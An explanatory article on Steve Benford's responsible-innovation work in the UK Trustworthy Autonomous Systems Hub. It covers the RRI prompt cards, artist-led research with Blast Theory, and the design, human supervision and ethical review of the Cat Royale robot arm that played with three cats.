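# Steve Benford on responsible research and innovation in autonomous systems

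## Responsible innovation, the TAS Hub and Benford's work with artists

Steve Benford is a professor of computer science at the University of Nottingham. He works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use and experience computers. He helps artists build public works with new technology, then studies how people respond to them. The university's *Steve Benford* page lists him as a co-founder of its Mixed Reality Laboratory, where researchers work on experiences that combine the physical and the digital. His current fellowship, Somabotics, is about robots and the human body. On its *People* page, he describes working with artists "to create, tour and study artworks", from which he draws new concepts, methods and tools.

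Benford has long worked with Blast Theory, a group of artists based in Brighton. They met when the group was testing projections onto a water spray during a residency in Nottingham. They had made 12 artworks together by the twentieth anniversary of the collaboration, which Blast Theory marked by publishing a conversation between Benford and the artist Matt Adams. The partnership later became part of a national research programme on autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out some actions without a person directing each one. The notes to Riley's *Living With AI Podcast*, the programme's own series, list Benford as "TAS Creative Lead". Blast Theory became "ambassadorial lead partner" of the programme's artistic strand, helping to curate it and making its flagship work, Cat Royale (2023), in which a robot arm played with three cats for twelve days.

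### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, put £33 million into the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. The TAS Hub, a coordinating centre that the University of Southampton runs with Nottingham and King's College London, received £12 million of that (University of Southampton, *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, 2020).

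The Hub's founders had public opinion in mind from the start. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page from the Nottingham institute that took part, cites genetically modified crops and fracking as cases where public opinion dramatically affected an industry. It concludes that autonomous systems have to pass formal assurance and certification, and also the more subjective judgement of users, industry and the public. The motive is partly commercial, which creates some tension, because the public may have good reasons to turn against a technology. But the need for this subjective judgement gives artists a role, because engineers can't find out in a laboratory whether people would want a robot looking after someone they love.

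### Anticipate, reflect, engage, act

The Hub built its programme around responsible research and innovation (RRI), which means considering the effects of research on people and the environment early enough to change the work. RRI overlaps with two older duties, research ethics and research integrity. The *RRI Toolkit* from Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a later UKRI programme, distinguishes RRI from both. Research ethics mainly protects the people who take part in a study or whose data it uses, while research integrity concerns good practice in the research itself. A project can meet both duties and still produce something that harms people who never took part.

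In Britain, RRI is usually organised around the AREA framework of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds computing and engineering. Each of the four letters in AREA stands for an activity.

EPSRC tells its researchers that anticipating means describing and analysing the impacts, intended or not, that might arise. It asks them to explore economic, social and environmental possibilities that would otherwise get little discussion, rather than to make predictions.

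Reflection means that researchers examine why they are doing the work, what they are assuming and what they do not know. EPSRC also includes how they have framed the problem, which is often the hardest thing for a team to see from inside.

Engagement means discussing and debating those possibilities and doubts with other people. According to RAi UK, engaging early lets people who will use a product or live with it shape the research while it is still easy to change, and may help the team avoid a public outcry later.

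For the last activity, act, EPSRC asks researchers to use what they have learned from the other three to influence the direction of their research. A team that runs a workshop and then carries on as planned has not completed the cycle, unless the workshop gave it good reasons to keep the plan.

EPSRC says it does not wish to be prescriptive about method, and accepts that detailed consideration may be premature or even unwarranted in some research. That is sensible for a funder whose grants run from pure mathematics to robotics, but it means researchers are told to anticipate, reflect, engage and act without being shown an obvious place to start.

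### A deck of cards

The Hub developed the RRI Prompts and Practice Cards to address that problem. Virginia Portillo, Chris Greenhalgh, Peter Craigon and Carolyn Ten Holter wrote the paper on them, *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* (2023); Benford was not an author. The team started from AREA-Plus, an extended version of the framework that crosses the four activities with four headings (purpose, product, people and process) to form a grid of 16 cells with questions in each. AREA-Plus gives no order for working through the cells, and the team found that existing card tools either needed an hour or two, covered a project from only one perspective or gave little practical direction. They wanted a group to be able to use the cards in 20 to 60 minutes and leave with a task to do.

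Each of the 16 main "aspect" cards has questions on its top half and suggested actions on its bottom half. The table condenses the questions in the current deck. The full deck is on Cardographer, a Nottingham website for card tools.

| | Purpose | Product | People | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anticipate** | Should we do this work, and who benefits? | How will it affect animals, plants and communities? | Whom will it help, harm or exclude? | What risks do participants and the team run? |
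| **Reflect** | Who opposes it, and are there reasons not to do it? | How could someone misuse it, and what if it goes wrong? | How diverse are the team and the participants? | What do we assume, and when do we stop to think? |
| **Engage** | Does the public know about it and accept its aims? | How can outsiders influence the product? | Which groups have we overlooked, and who could represent them? | Can outsiders shape the goals or the methods? |
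| **Act** | How can we reduce inequality or inform regulation? | How can others build on the results? | What training do people need? | What can we learn for this project and the next? |

The makers reviewed several definitions of RRI, set up an advisory group with backgrounds in ethics, law, computing and social science, and redrafted until each card held one distinct idea. Their first public deck, in August 2022, had 18 aspect cards because they had split two cells. They feared, for example, that a single card for "socially desirable" and "sustainable" would lead people to neglect one of them. They also added five sorting cards, labelled with phrases such as "Quick wins", so that a group could rank its concerns.

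Portillo and colleagues then ran twelve sessions, averaging 14 people each. Participants found the deck easy to handle and most of the concepts clear. First-year doctoral students, who had to write a responsible innovation plan for their projects, reported that the cards made them think of risks they had not considered. Some users found the cards on research conduct, training and open science self-evident, others found science education irrelevant, and people thought the title "Hard to reach" was inappropriate. Several wanted 16 cards to match the grid, and the 2023 version has 16.

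*Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice Cards* (Portillo, 2024) reports that by October 2024 the project had distributed more than 300 printed decks and used the cards in over 50 workshops and other events. The BBC drew on them for its own toolkit. RAi UK recommends them as a starting point, and representatives of all its largest "Keystone" projects said they had used them to prepare their proposals. In a preliminary survey, all 61 respondents responded positively to the cards.

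This is good evidence that people like the cards, but weak evidence that the cards change research. The makers or their colleagues ran most of the early sessions, and nobody compared projects that used the deck with projects that did not. Portillo writes that card sessions changed the course of UKRI-funded projects, but she does not say which projects or how. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot study using surveys and interviews with EPSRC-funded researchers, started from the broader observation that little empirical work had tested whether training in responsible innovation changes design practice. In *Reflections on Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*, Perez Vallejos, Dowthwaite and colleagues (2023) introduced twelve papers by researchers who had tried responsible innovation, but left open whether and how to measure its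 effect.

Portillo and Elvira Perez wrote in the deck's launch post, Horizon Digital Economy Research's *RRI into practice!*, that using the cards does not mean researchers are "doing RRI". They offered the deck as a way to start a discussion that researchers on busy projects tend to skip. Lack of time was the barrier researchers mentioned to them most often.

### Two cards and a robot lawnmower

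A robot lawnmower can illustrate the cards' uses and limits, though neither the makers of the deck nor Benford's team worked through this case. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024), the design paper on Cat Royale that Benford co-wrote, cites mowers that injure hedgehogs as an extreme case of a machine whose designers gave no thought to the animals around it.

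Suppose a company's engineers are designing an autonomous mower and pick up the Sustainability card from the anticipate row. One of its questions is how the product will affect animals and plants. They have been thinking about lawns and owners, but to answer this they have to list what else is on a lawn, and when. Hedgehogs, for example, are active mainly at dusk and at night, when the mower can also be running.

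They turn next to Unintended Consequences, from the reflect row. The card's question about what negative consequences the work might have is more useful here than "What might happen if it goes wrong?", the question engineers are most used to. The latter could mislead them, because a mower that cuts whatever lies in its path is working as designed. Considering the negative consequences, the team can decide to set the default timetable to daylight hours, change the blade, and test the machine against something the size of a hedgehog.

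The cards cannot supply test results. For *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) ran 18 models of robotic mower into dead hedgehogs. Some models did extensive damage and some consistently did none, so the injuries are avoidable. No model detected a hedgehog without touching it, which suggests that design teams should not rely on sensors of that generation. A follow-up study of 19 models, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, led to a proposed standard safety test and perhaps a label for buyers.

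All of this came after the mowers were in people's gardens, and governments are still dealing with the consequences. ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026) reported in August that municipalities in the German state of Hesse have banned robot mowing at night. The government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposes such a ban and prefers public information and wildlife-friendly gardens, but the cantonal parliament will decide, according to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026). Both approaches try to change what owners do with a machine they already have. An hour with two cards at the design stage would have taken little effort by comparison, but it would have helped only if somebody in the room had the authority to change the blade.

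### How artist-led research works

Benford's own method predates the Hub. Benford, Adams and colleagues (2013) named it in *Performance-Led Research in the Wild*, looking back over fifteen years of projects. "In the wild" means in galleries, at festivals and on city streets instead of in a laboratory. They divide the approach into three activities (practice, studies and theory) that inform one another throughout a project.

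Schneiders and colleagues describe how these collaborations usually work. Artists and computer scientists first get to know each other, often over years. The artists then propose a work. The researchers' technology may have inspired it, and a research grant may pay for part of it, but the vision belongs to the artists, who often take the technology in a direction its developers did not expect and are sometimes openly critical of it. The researchers help build the hardware and software over several versions, and audiences see the work in early performances. In return, the researchers study how the artists made their decisions and how audiences responded, and reflect on both, aiming to develop ideas that other designers can use.

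The sequence produced a result in an earlier Blast Theory piece, *Can You See Me Now?*. Performers ran through real streets while satellite positioning placed their avatars in a virtual model of the city. The positioning was unreliable, and Adams recalls that a runner could appear to jump to a street 200 metres away in a split second and flip back five minutes later. Yet members of the public often overlooked the fault and made it part of the experience. Benford says the team used the work in a paper to develop the idea of "seams", the gaps where technologies join badly, and of designs that exploit those gaps instead of hiding them. A laboratory test would have caught the positioning error but probably would not have shown how an audience would respond to it.

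Benford gives three reasons for working with artists. He and his colleagues care about making cultural works for their own sake, artists bring ideas and challenges that make the research more inventive, and theatre is a laboratory where the public can encounter new technology quickly and repeatedly. *TAS for Cats* (Schneiders, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on Cat Royale that Benford also co-wrote, gives much the same reasons and adds that performances are a "relatively safe" laboratory and that the creative industries matter to the economy.

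The third reason bears most directly on responsible innovation, and Benford's best argument for it concerns personal data. He says people cannot sensibly answer an abstract question about whether they mind a company holding their data, because the answer depends on which data, for what purpose and with what result. A work such as Blast Theory's *Karen* (2015) has them make particular choices and see the consequences. Benford has also had blunt criticism from an audience, at a virtual reality performance that his lab staged before the collaboration with Blast Theory. The technology worked well, but the audience was hostile about the lack of content or meaning, and he says they were "quite right".

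### Artists and the four activities

Much of this fits AREA. An artwork with a working robot in it supports anticipation by showing people a possible future before anyone sells it. Public showings are a form of engagement, although watching a finished piece gives a visitor far less influence than helping to design one. The studies and the theory are a form of reflection, and they benefit from months of involvement by artists who don't share the engineers' assumptions. Alan Chamberlain and Greenhalgh, leaders of the Hub's RRI work, also saw the connection, and in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *TAS RRI* they describe artists as a possible bridge between research, policymakers and the public.

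Acting is the harder case. Artists change the direction of the research from the first day of a project, because the researchers build what the artists propose. But a company outside the project that makes lawnmowers or care robots has no obligation to take notice. Tours can reach many people. REF's *Transforming Theatre, Games and Television*, an impact case study on the Nottingham lab's work with Blast Theory, reports an audience of more than 200,000 at 40 venues in 18 countries. That audience may not have included any product teams.

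Artist-led work differs from filling in a checklist mainly in where the questions come from. The cards contain questions written in advance for any project, which a team can answer around a table without building anything. In artist-led work, many of the questions arise only because people are trying to make a particular machine do a particular thing in front of an audience, and a wrong answer has consequences that evening. This also makes the work slow. Cat Royale took eighteen months to design, while using the deck takes less than an hour.

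Artists also have no duty to cover every issue. If sustainability does not interest them, it may never come up, whereas a team laying out all 16 cards will at least have to look at it. Greenhalgh co-authored both the cards and the 2013 paper, and the Hub funded both the deck and Cat Royale, so the Nottingham researchers evidently do not see the two approaches as rivals. The difficulties that Benford and colleagues list for their method include balancing artistic and research interests, managing relationships, and dealing with ethics, which is harder when nobody knows until late in the process exactly what the artists will make.

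## Designing and supervising a robot that plays with cats

The TAS Hub had asked Blast Theory for an artwork about trust in autonomous systems. In Cat Royale, the robot arm's task was to make the cats happier. The three cats were Ghostbuster and two of his offspring, Clover and Pumpkin. They spent six hours a day with the arm for twelve days in the spring of 2023, and it offered them more than 500 activities, an average of one every eight or nine minutes.

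The artists called the enclosure a "cat utopia". It had high perches, walkways, dens, plants, a scratching post and a water fountain, and food was always available, so the cats never had to play to eat. The robot arm stood in the middle beside four magnetic racks of toys. Eight iPhones filmed everything, and the people running the work watched through one-way glass from a control room.

### One game from start to finish

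Schneiders and colleagues describe a typical game minute by minute. At 17:47 on the ninth day, the decision engine, the software that recommended games, proposed a "helicopter" game for Ghostbuster, using a small feathered propeller on a string. The lead artist decided whether to accept each proposal or ask for another. Once the artist had agreed, the robot operator started the arm's pre-programmed movements and kept a finger on a dead man's switch, a button that lets the arm move only while pressed.

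The arm picked up the toy and swung it towards the centre of the room. Pumpkin pounced about a minute later, and then Ghostbuster joined in while Clover watched from a den near the ceiling. At 17:54 the arm put the toy back, and Ghostbuster's "happiness score" rose by 3%.

That score combined two measures. According to Blast Theory's *Cat Royale* project page, the welfare officer set a percentage for each cat every morning, based on how stressed it looked. After each game, the artists rated every cat's engagement from 0 to 5 on the Participation in Play scale. These ratings adjusted the percentage during the day and also served as training data for the decision engine.

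At first the engine had no ratings, so it mostly proposed games at random. As ratings accumulated, it increasingly proposed games that had scored well with a particular cat. Computer scientists call trying options at random exploration and using past results exploitation. *Decoding AI Art* (Salimbeni, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Benford co-supervised, describes the method as a multi-armed bandit, a name that comes from a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to keep playing. A setting called epsilon controls how often such a program chooses at random. At 0.3, for example, about three proposals in ten would be random and the rest would be the highest-rated game so far.

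Salimbeni wrote the engine, but a later paper co-authored by Salimbeni and Benford calls it a "rule-based system" (Cao, Tandavanitj and colleagues (2025), in *Cat Royale*). The thesis is much more detailed and probably the better guide. According to the thesis, the original plan was for a computer vision system to recognise what the cats were doing and judge how happy they were. Volunteers labelled 7,353 videos to train it, but in the end the engine used only the cats' location, and even that feed was still missing on 21 March, five days after the first trial with the cats. People supplied the scores by hand. Cao and colleagues blame a lack of training data, strict safety requirements and a tight timetable, and conclude that the intelligence behind the robot was "largely human, not artificial".

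### Safeguards

The cats' most basic protection was the arm's weakness. The team chose a Kinova Gen3 lite, which can lift only 0.5 kg and reach 0.76 metres. Its top speed is 25 centimetres a second, much slower than walking pace. The arm played with the cats using toys they could safely bite and claw, and did not touch the cats directly. Their food, litter trays and beds were out of its reach, and they could watch from above before deciding whether to come down. They could get away from the arm but could not leave the room by themselves.

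The other safeguards depended on people. Besides the dead man's switch, the operator had an emergency stop that cut all power to the robot, but never needed it to protect the cats. Every 15 minutes, a tablet prompted the welfare officer to examine each cat's posture, tail, eyes, ears, whiskers and voice, and to rate its stress from 1 (fully relaxed) to 7 (terrified). Benford, Garrett and colleagues note in *Tangles* (2025) that the officer could require the team to withdraw the cats but never intervened. The cats also had five days to get used to the place beforehand, and their owner stayed at the studio throughout.

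In *TAS for Cats*, Schneiders and colleagues compare this arrangement with an idealised Cat Royale that would watch the cats, work out what they wanted and play with them unaided. They discuss the difference under the headings of autonomy, trustworthiness and responsibility. The robot's autonomy was limited because people had to approve and monitor its actions. The cats lost some autonomy when they entered the enclosure, and the designers tried to compensate by giving them more choices inside.

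Trustworthiness included the cats' safety, but the team also had to trust the cats not to wreck the robot, and the artists had to trust that the whole arrangement would produce something worth watching. If the cats had never played, they would have been safe, but the project would have failed as art and as research. The paper describes artists, engineers and animal specialists sharing responsibility. It also raises the question of whether the cats were participants in the design, since the team hoped to learn from hundreds of play sessions with them.

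These aims can conflict. A team that needs a good show has an incentive to keep offering games to a cat that would rather sleep. This is one reason to have a welfare officer whose job does not depend on the show.

### Rejections, a feather boa and a tug-of-war

The artists rejected 226 of the engine's proposals and requested 17 activities themselves. Schneiders and colleagues do not give the total number of proposals, so the rejection rate can only be estimated. If the robot performed 500 activities, including the 17 requests, it carried out 483 of the engine's proposals. Adding the 226 rejections gives 709 proposals, of which the artists rejected about 32%. The true share is probably a little lower, because the robot performed more than 500 activities.

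Some proposals were rejected for practical reasons, such as a ball stuck in the ball run or a badly calibrated game that was liable to "break" the arm. Others were too repetitive or would have given a cat too many treats. The artists mostly made requests when they wanted to try a new game or saw an opportunity, such as when Clover was looking at the ball run.

Nick Tandavanitj of Blast Theory told Salimbeni that the engine's decisions sometimes led to long "plateaus" in which neither the cats nor the arm did anything. The artists knew that viewers expect activity, so they occasionally suggested a game themselves.

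These decisions affected what the engine could learn. A rejected game produced no score, so the engine learned least about the games the artists rejected most often. When they rejected a game as repetitive, they may also have held back one that the engine had correctly identified as a favourite. When the operator took over mid-game, the cats' scores reflected a partly improvised game. Matt Adams also decided against adding a "do nothing, relax" option, so the engine could not learn when a cat preferred to be left alone.

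In *Cat Royale*, Adams, Tandavanitj and colleagues (2025) count more than 50 types of game, so each was played about ten times on average. That is little data for comparing dozens of games across three cats whose moods changed during the day, though it may be enough to notice that Clover loved the orange bird.

On the third day, the robot arm was swinging a feather boa towards the centre of the room when the boa caught on a pipe of the ball run. If the arm had continued, it could have broken the pipe and sent pieces into the cats. The operator released the switch, which stopped the arm, then used six on-screen sliders, one for each joint, to untangle the boa and finish the game. After the session, the team shortened the stick that held the boa.

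On the tenth day, Clover did not want to give up the orange bird at the end of a game. She found that she could overpower one of the arm's joints by pulling at a certain angle, which unlocked the joint and let part of the arm drop. The operator got an error message and briefly could not move the robot. Clover eventually tore the bird away and dragged it off. Its string caught on the water fountain and tipped it over.

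Schneiders and colleagues see a benefit in Clover getting her prey, because some researchers worry that screen games arouse a cat's hunting instinct without ever letting it catch anything. The incident was also a failure of control. A dead man's switch stops an arm that is moving under power, but it does not stop a joint from giving way under a cat's weight. At that point the cats' safety depended on the much earlier decision to use a small, light robot. *Charting the Ecosystem of Trust in Cat Royale* reports that in similar struggles the operator had to judge when to let go of a toy so that it would not spring back and hit the cat.

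### Designing the robot's world

Schneiders and colleagues' first design conclusion is that designers should plan a robot's surroundings along with the robot. They call the result a "robot world" and describe it using part of the writer Stewart Brand's scheme for how buildings change. "Stuff" means loose objects such as toys, the "space plan" is the layout, and "services" include power, cabling and access for repairs.

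The toys were an easy way to make the arm more capable. A piece of string moves in ways that would be hard to program, and a new toy gives the robot a new game. Toys also drew the cats' attention away from the arm and softened any collision, although they made collisions and tangles more likely. The layout gave the cats places to watch from and kept the racks out of their reach. The colours had to suit the cats, look good on film and help the vision system tell one animal from another.

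The feather boa is good evidence for this conclusion, because the team solved the problem with a shorter stick, without making the robot cleverer. Schneiders and colleagues also cite Moxi, a hospital robot that handles doors by reading stickers its makers put on them. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners already rearrange their furniture to suit the robots.

In an interview for Kinship's *Can AI Raise a Cat?*, Benford says that accommodating such a robot at home might take "quite some significant interior redesign". The University of Nottingham's *Cats purrfectly demonstrate what it takes to trust robots* (2024) presents this as a new role for interior design. The redesign would also be a cost to the household rather than the manufacturer.

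### Keeping people involved

Second, Schneiders and colleagues argue that designers should try to make roles like those of the operator, artists and welfare officer in the control room more rewarding instead of removing them. An engineer might see these people as temporary substitutes for unwritten software. But a robot is patient and precise, while a person can read an animal's reactions and improvise, so the two might play with a cat better together than either would alone. An owner who had been out all day might enjoy watching and rating clips of the cat, and the ratings would also train the robot.

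Schneiders and colleagues go further, saying that responsibility for animal welfare and recovery from breakdowns "cannot be outsourced to autonomous systems". Twelve days with one robot cannot establish that. The project shows that this system needed people, and better software might take over some of what they did. The argument about relationships is stronger because it would apply even if the software were excellent. Schneiders and colleagues share earlier researchers' concern that technology for monitoring pets could weaken the bond between owner and animal, and a robot that did all the playing might have the same effect.

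Speaking to Kinship, Benford makes a similar case. He suggests designing "AI that requires human involvement" and helps people understand the world in new ways, perhaps by teaching owners how their cats like to play. He says that most real AI applications have people working behind the scenes, and that the key is to make their work rewarding. He sees the technology as a tool for caring for pets, not a replacement for people.

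But he also says that the robot might comfort animals while their owners are out, when nobody would be there to hold down the switch. Watching the clips in the evening would keep owners involved, but it would not let them stop the arm while they were out. A home version would need a remote operator unless it was harmless enough to run without one.

Benford and colleagues later extended the idea of a robot world to cover everything that made Cat Royale trustworthy. They define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, and trustworthiness as the qualities that justify that trust. Their "ecosystem of trust" has five layers, which extend outwards from the robot.

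| Layer | In Cat Royale | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal workspace | The enclosure | A weak arm, safe toys, places to retreat |
| Orchestration | The control room | An operator, artists, a welfare officer and a vision mixer, who edited the film live |
| Wider workplace | The artists' studio | Locked doors, toy repairs, daily reviews, rest away from the robot |
| Organisational culture | Developers and advisers | Veterinary advice, ethical review, a plan for handling a media crisis |
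| Public sphere | Audiences | Scrutiny from visitors, the press and social media |

The framework is a useful reminder of work that is easy to leave out of a budget, such as maintaining more than 50 toy attachments, when a loose one could have hurt a cat. But the framework comes from a single project and does not indicate which layers matter most or how much of each is enough. Benford and colleagues say it is not a "cook book" and offer it as a starting point for mapping other robots.

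### Did it make the cats happy?

Schneiders and colleagues did not formally evaluate how well the robot played. They considered the project a success because the cats lived with the robot for twelve days without being injured or needing to be withdrawn, waited at the door to be let in, and came down from their perches to play for minutes at a time. The welfare officer and the owner shared the team's impression that the cats enjoyed it. In June 2023 the university announced that "initial observations show that they liked it" (University of Nottingham's *Are cats and AI the puurrrrfect partnership?* (2023)).

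The evidence on safety is fairly good, since an injury would have been hard to miss and a specialist was watching. The evidence on enjoyment is weaker, because there were only three cats, all from one family, and most of the people judging the result had worked on the project. Cats that wait at a door may want the treats or the perches more than the robot. The team did not compare the robot with a person waving the same toys, or the engine's choices with random ones. According to the design paper, the cats did not appear to get bored, but Salimbeni reports that the system had difficulty when they responded less to their favourite games. The welfare officer's schedule implies nearly 300 stress ratings for each cat, but the paper does not summarise them or the play scores.

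The happiness score also has problems. It uses the Participation in Play scale, which Jacklyn Ellis of the Toronto Humane Society created to monitor cats in an animal shelter. *Beyond "Doing Better"* (Ellis, 2022) uses it alongside three other scales, because a single measure missed signs of progress that the others picked up. Her raters agreed closely after an hour's training and a test on 30 video clips. Schneiders and colleagues report no such training for the artists and no second rater to check their scores. They also describe the scale in reverse, since 0 is the best score in the original. That would do no harm if the artists were consistent, but it makes it easy to make mistakes when comparing their scores with those from other studies.

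Ellis also notes that critics have faulted the Cat Stress Score, the welfare officer's scale, for missing some signs of stress, such as a cat pretending to be asleep.

Engagement is still a reasonable thing to measure. *Cats just want to have fun*, a study of play and welfare in domestic cats, found that more playful cats, and cats that played more kinds of game, tended to have higher quality-of-life scores. This association does not show that an extra game makes a particular cat happier. A contented cat dozing on a perch gets a low score for play, so a program designed to maximise that score could disturb it.

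The artists knew that the word "happiness" was contentious. Tandavanitj told Salimbeni that happiness is already a disputed goal for humans, and that applying it to cats and then to AI was meant to make people ask why anyone would try. That is a good defence of the artwork, but it doesn't solve the problem that the decision engine had to treat the number as if it were correct.

Schneiders and colleagues make more modest claims than those in the publicity. They call Cat Royale an "existence proof", meaning that one working example shows that a general-purpose robot can repeatedly engage cats in what looks like natural play. Three cats are enough to show this. They say the system is unlikely to transfer directly to homes because of its size, its cost, the people it needs and the clutter in homes, and that the project could not show whether a robot would have the same effect there. They describe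 the engine as learning which activities raised each cat's score, but in their discussion they say more cautiously that a future robot may be able to learn what individual cats prefer.

Other researchers may be able to test more of this. The project has 576 hours of video and a log of every game, and Cao and colleagues plan to release an open dataset. People outside the project could then rate the games without knowing which ones the engine recommended.

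## Getting ethical approval for a robot among animals

Before the cats could meet the robot, the Cat Royale team needed approval from a university ethics committee. They eventually dealt with three of these committees, which review research on people or animals before it starts. Benford already knew that artworks fit badly into this system. In *The Ethical Implications of HCI's Turn to the Cultural* (2015), he, Greenhalgh and colleagues described what happens when a project must follow the ethical rules of both artists and universities.

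### Two sets of rules

Their material came from a three-day workshop in February 2013, at which 38 artists, curators, researchers and others compared works that had raised ethical problems. Under university rules, which come largely from medicine and experimental psychology, researchers identify the risks in advance, explain the procedure and ask participants to agree to it. Artists often hold back the details, because surprise is part of the work, and judge how far to push people during the performance.

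*The Malthusian Paradox* (2012) shows how the two can interfere. Players of this game followed a story about a scientific conspiracy through websites, phone calls and staged events in real places. They treated the Nottingham researchers studying the game as characters, however the researchers explained themselves, and some kept visiting one of them at the university after it had ended. Signing a consent form does little to establish informed consent if the player thinks the form is part of the story.

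Withdrawal can be just as awkward. In an experiment by the artist Brendan Walker that broadcast people's reactions on fairground rides, one rider used the live audio link to ask the operators to stop because the person in the next seat was terrified. The operators carried on. Stopping might have taken longer than finishing the ride and been more humiliating, but the operators were making that decision for someone who had not spoken. The people looking after the cats would have to make the same kind of judgement.

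Benford and colleagues proposed in 2015 that researchers on such projects should put less effort into removing every risk beforehand and more into negotiating problems as they arise and debating them with audiences afterwards, or "on the way out". The debate could take place in reviews, blogs, panels and interviews. They added that the risks should be no greater than those of everyday life and that audiences should have a real voice. This approach suits adults who can complain or join a panel, but cats can't do either, so most of the ethical work for them had to come before and during the show.

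### Three committees in eighteen months

*Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* (Benford, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full account of the ethical review, which ran for eighteen months alongside the design. To prepare, the team recruited specialists in cat behaviour and in animal-computer interaction (ACI), the study and design of technology for animals as participants with interests of their own. They also took advice from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, and decided to house the cats in the artists' private studio and show only video in galleries.

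The team first went to the university's Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, which has a legal duty to oversee research involving animals. Its members, who include vets, scientists and lay people, weigh a project's scientific benefit against its harm to the animals. One adviser informally pointed out that the draft named cat welfare as the main goal but read as though the purpose was to explore public feelings about automation. The formal application then failed. The committee said that "there was no clear experimental design" and that the team needed to clarify what data it would collect.

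The team responded by rewriting the objectives to balance the benefits to cats and people. They explained that the project combined an artwork with technology development, that cats would help shape the design over several versions, and that it would not test hypotheses about cat psychology. The committee accepted that much of the data might be subjective and let the team start introducing cats to the robot as part of the design process, provided they sent it updates. It remained worried about the "art versus science" divide and about damage to the university's reputation.

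Because of that worry, the team made a communications plan. The artists and the lead researcher would speak to the media, and the other researchers would stay anonymous at least through the filming and first publicity. They also prepared answers to likely questions, took media training and briefed the university press office.

The computer science committee then reviewed the human side of the project. It wanted more detail on interviews and surveys, on protecting people's identities in social media posts, and on whether cat welfare experts would be present. It was also concerned about the reputation of the university and of other researchers working on autonomous systems. It suggested that protesters might move on from these three cats to "AI being forced onto animals without their consent (and humans are next)", and asked the team to consider whether the project's own framing might provoke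 such reactions.

The team replied with a document explaining why the artists had chosen the deliberately ambiguous idea of a "cat utopia". They also accepted that their treatment of the cats should not be ambiguous, and promised to explain more clearly how they would meet the animals' needs. The committee approved the work involving people, but thought that questions about the cats and the wider risk to the university were outside its remit. The Faculty of Science therefore sent the project to a third committee, at the veterinary school.

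The veterinary committee saw the nearly final design in the last month of development. Most of its comments concerned the written welfare protocol. Members asked for a long enough settling-in period and for details of the stress scales and the welfare officer's training. They also asked whether the cats already lived together and whether anyone would monitor them in their living quarters. The team could deal with all of this fairly easily.

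The committee also feared that the public and other scientists would mistake the work for an experiment on animal behaviour. It required the team to present Cat Royale as a "one-off exercise" whose results could not be generalised to other cats, breeds or social groups, and agreed the wording for the website and press releases with the team. The restriction was reasonable because the work involved only three related cats. It applies to claims about how cats behave, so the team can still draw lessons about designing robots if they have separate evidence for them.

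### The 3Rs and animal-centred ethics

The first application ran into trouble partly because the committee and the ACI researchers had learned different ethics. Animal research committees work with the 3Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Replacement means using a method without animals, or a less sentient species, wherever possible. Reduction means using no more animals than the statistics require, and refinement means changing housing and procedures so that the animals suffer less. The three can conflict, since an experimenter who uses fewer animals may have to put each one through more.

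The 3Rs rest on the assumption that animals cannot consent to research and usually gain nothing from it, so someone must decide whether the benefit to society justifies the harm. Mancini and Nannoni (2022), in *Relevance, Impartiality, Welfare and Consent*, start instead from the assumption that animals are participants with a stake in the result. Clara Mancini, who developed the 2022 paper's principles for ACI, also worked on Cat Royale and co-wrote the paper on its ethical review.

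Relevance means the research should benefit the animals taking part. Impartiality means protecting every participant equally, whatever its species or supposed intelligence. Under the welfare principle, the interests of the individual animal come before those of science and society.

Researchers need both mediated and contingent consent. People give mediated consent on an animal's behalf, and between them they must understand the wider consequences, know the individual animal and have the legal authority to decide. The animal gives or withholds contingent consent by choosing to engage or stay away. This counts only if the animal has a real choice, so Mancini and Nannoni ask researchers to let animals explore the equipment, choose how to take part, and withdraw. They also ask researchers to keep watching for signs of dissent.

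The 3Rs and the ACI principles both favour refinement but differ on replacement. Mancini and Nannoni point out that it makes no sense to test a touchscreen for macaques on mice. For the same reason, a team designing a robot to play with cats will need cats at some stage. The two approaches differ more on harm. Under the 3Rs, a committee can approve a painful experiment if the expected benefit is large enough, whereas the ACI principles forbid it. Even a nearly harmless project can do badly when a committee weighs harms against scientific benefits, because without a hypothesis it can claim little benefit. Cat Royale's first application had this weakness.

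Mancini and Nannoni want their principles to complement the 3Rs. That seems right, because contingent consent depends on people reading an animal's behaviour correctly, and people who want a project to succeed may mistake tolerance for willingness.

### The closed door

The cats could avoid the robot but could not leave the enclosure by themselves, which was the strongest challenge to the claim that they had consented. The team had been discussing this since before the first application.

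Everyone agreed that a frightened or stressed cat should come out promptly. The veterinary committee and the team found it harder to decide what to do with a cat that was merely bored, or more interested in what was going on outside. The team decided against a cat door, partly because they wanted to keep the artwork running and partly for safety. The space outside was narrow, dark and full of cables and computers, and somebody might have left the door beyond it open for ventilation. They settled on keeping the door closed for three hours at a time, with the welfare officer or the owner able to have a cat removed if its welfare required it.

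Benford and colleagues defend the decision to keep the door closed using ACI ethics, which puts protection from physical and psychological harm first. They also acknowledge an artistic reason, which is that the audience would have had nothing to watch if the cats had walked out. They accept that the project lost whatever the cats might have expressed by coming and going as they liked.

The cats could not leave whenever they wanted, which was a substantial loss for a project meant to learn from their choices. A cat asleep on a perch might have been content, or might have left an hour earlier if it could. The cats waited at the door to be let in, but that does not show how long they wanted to stay.

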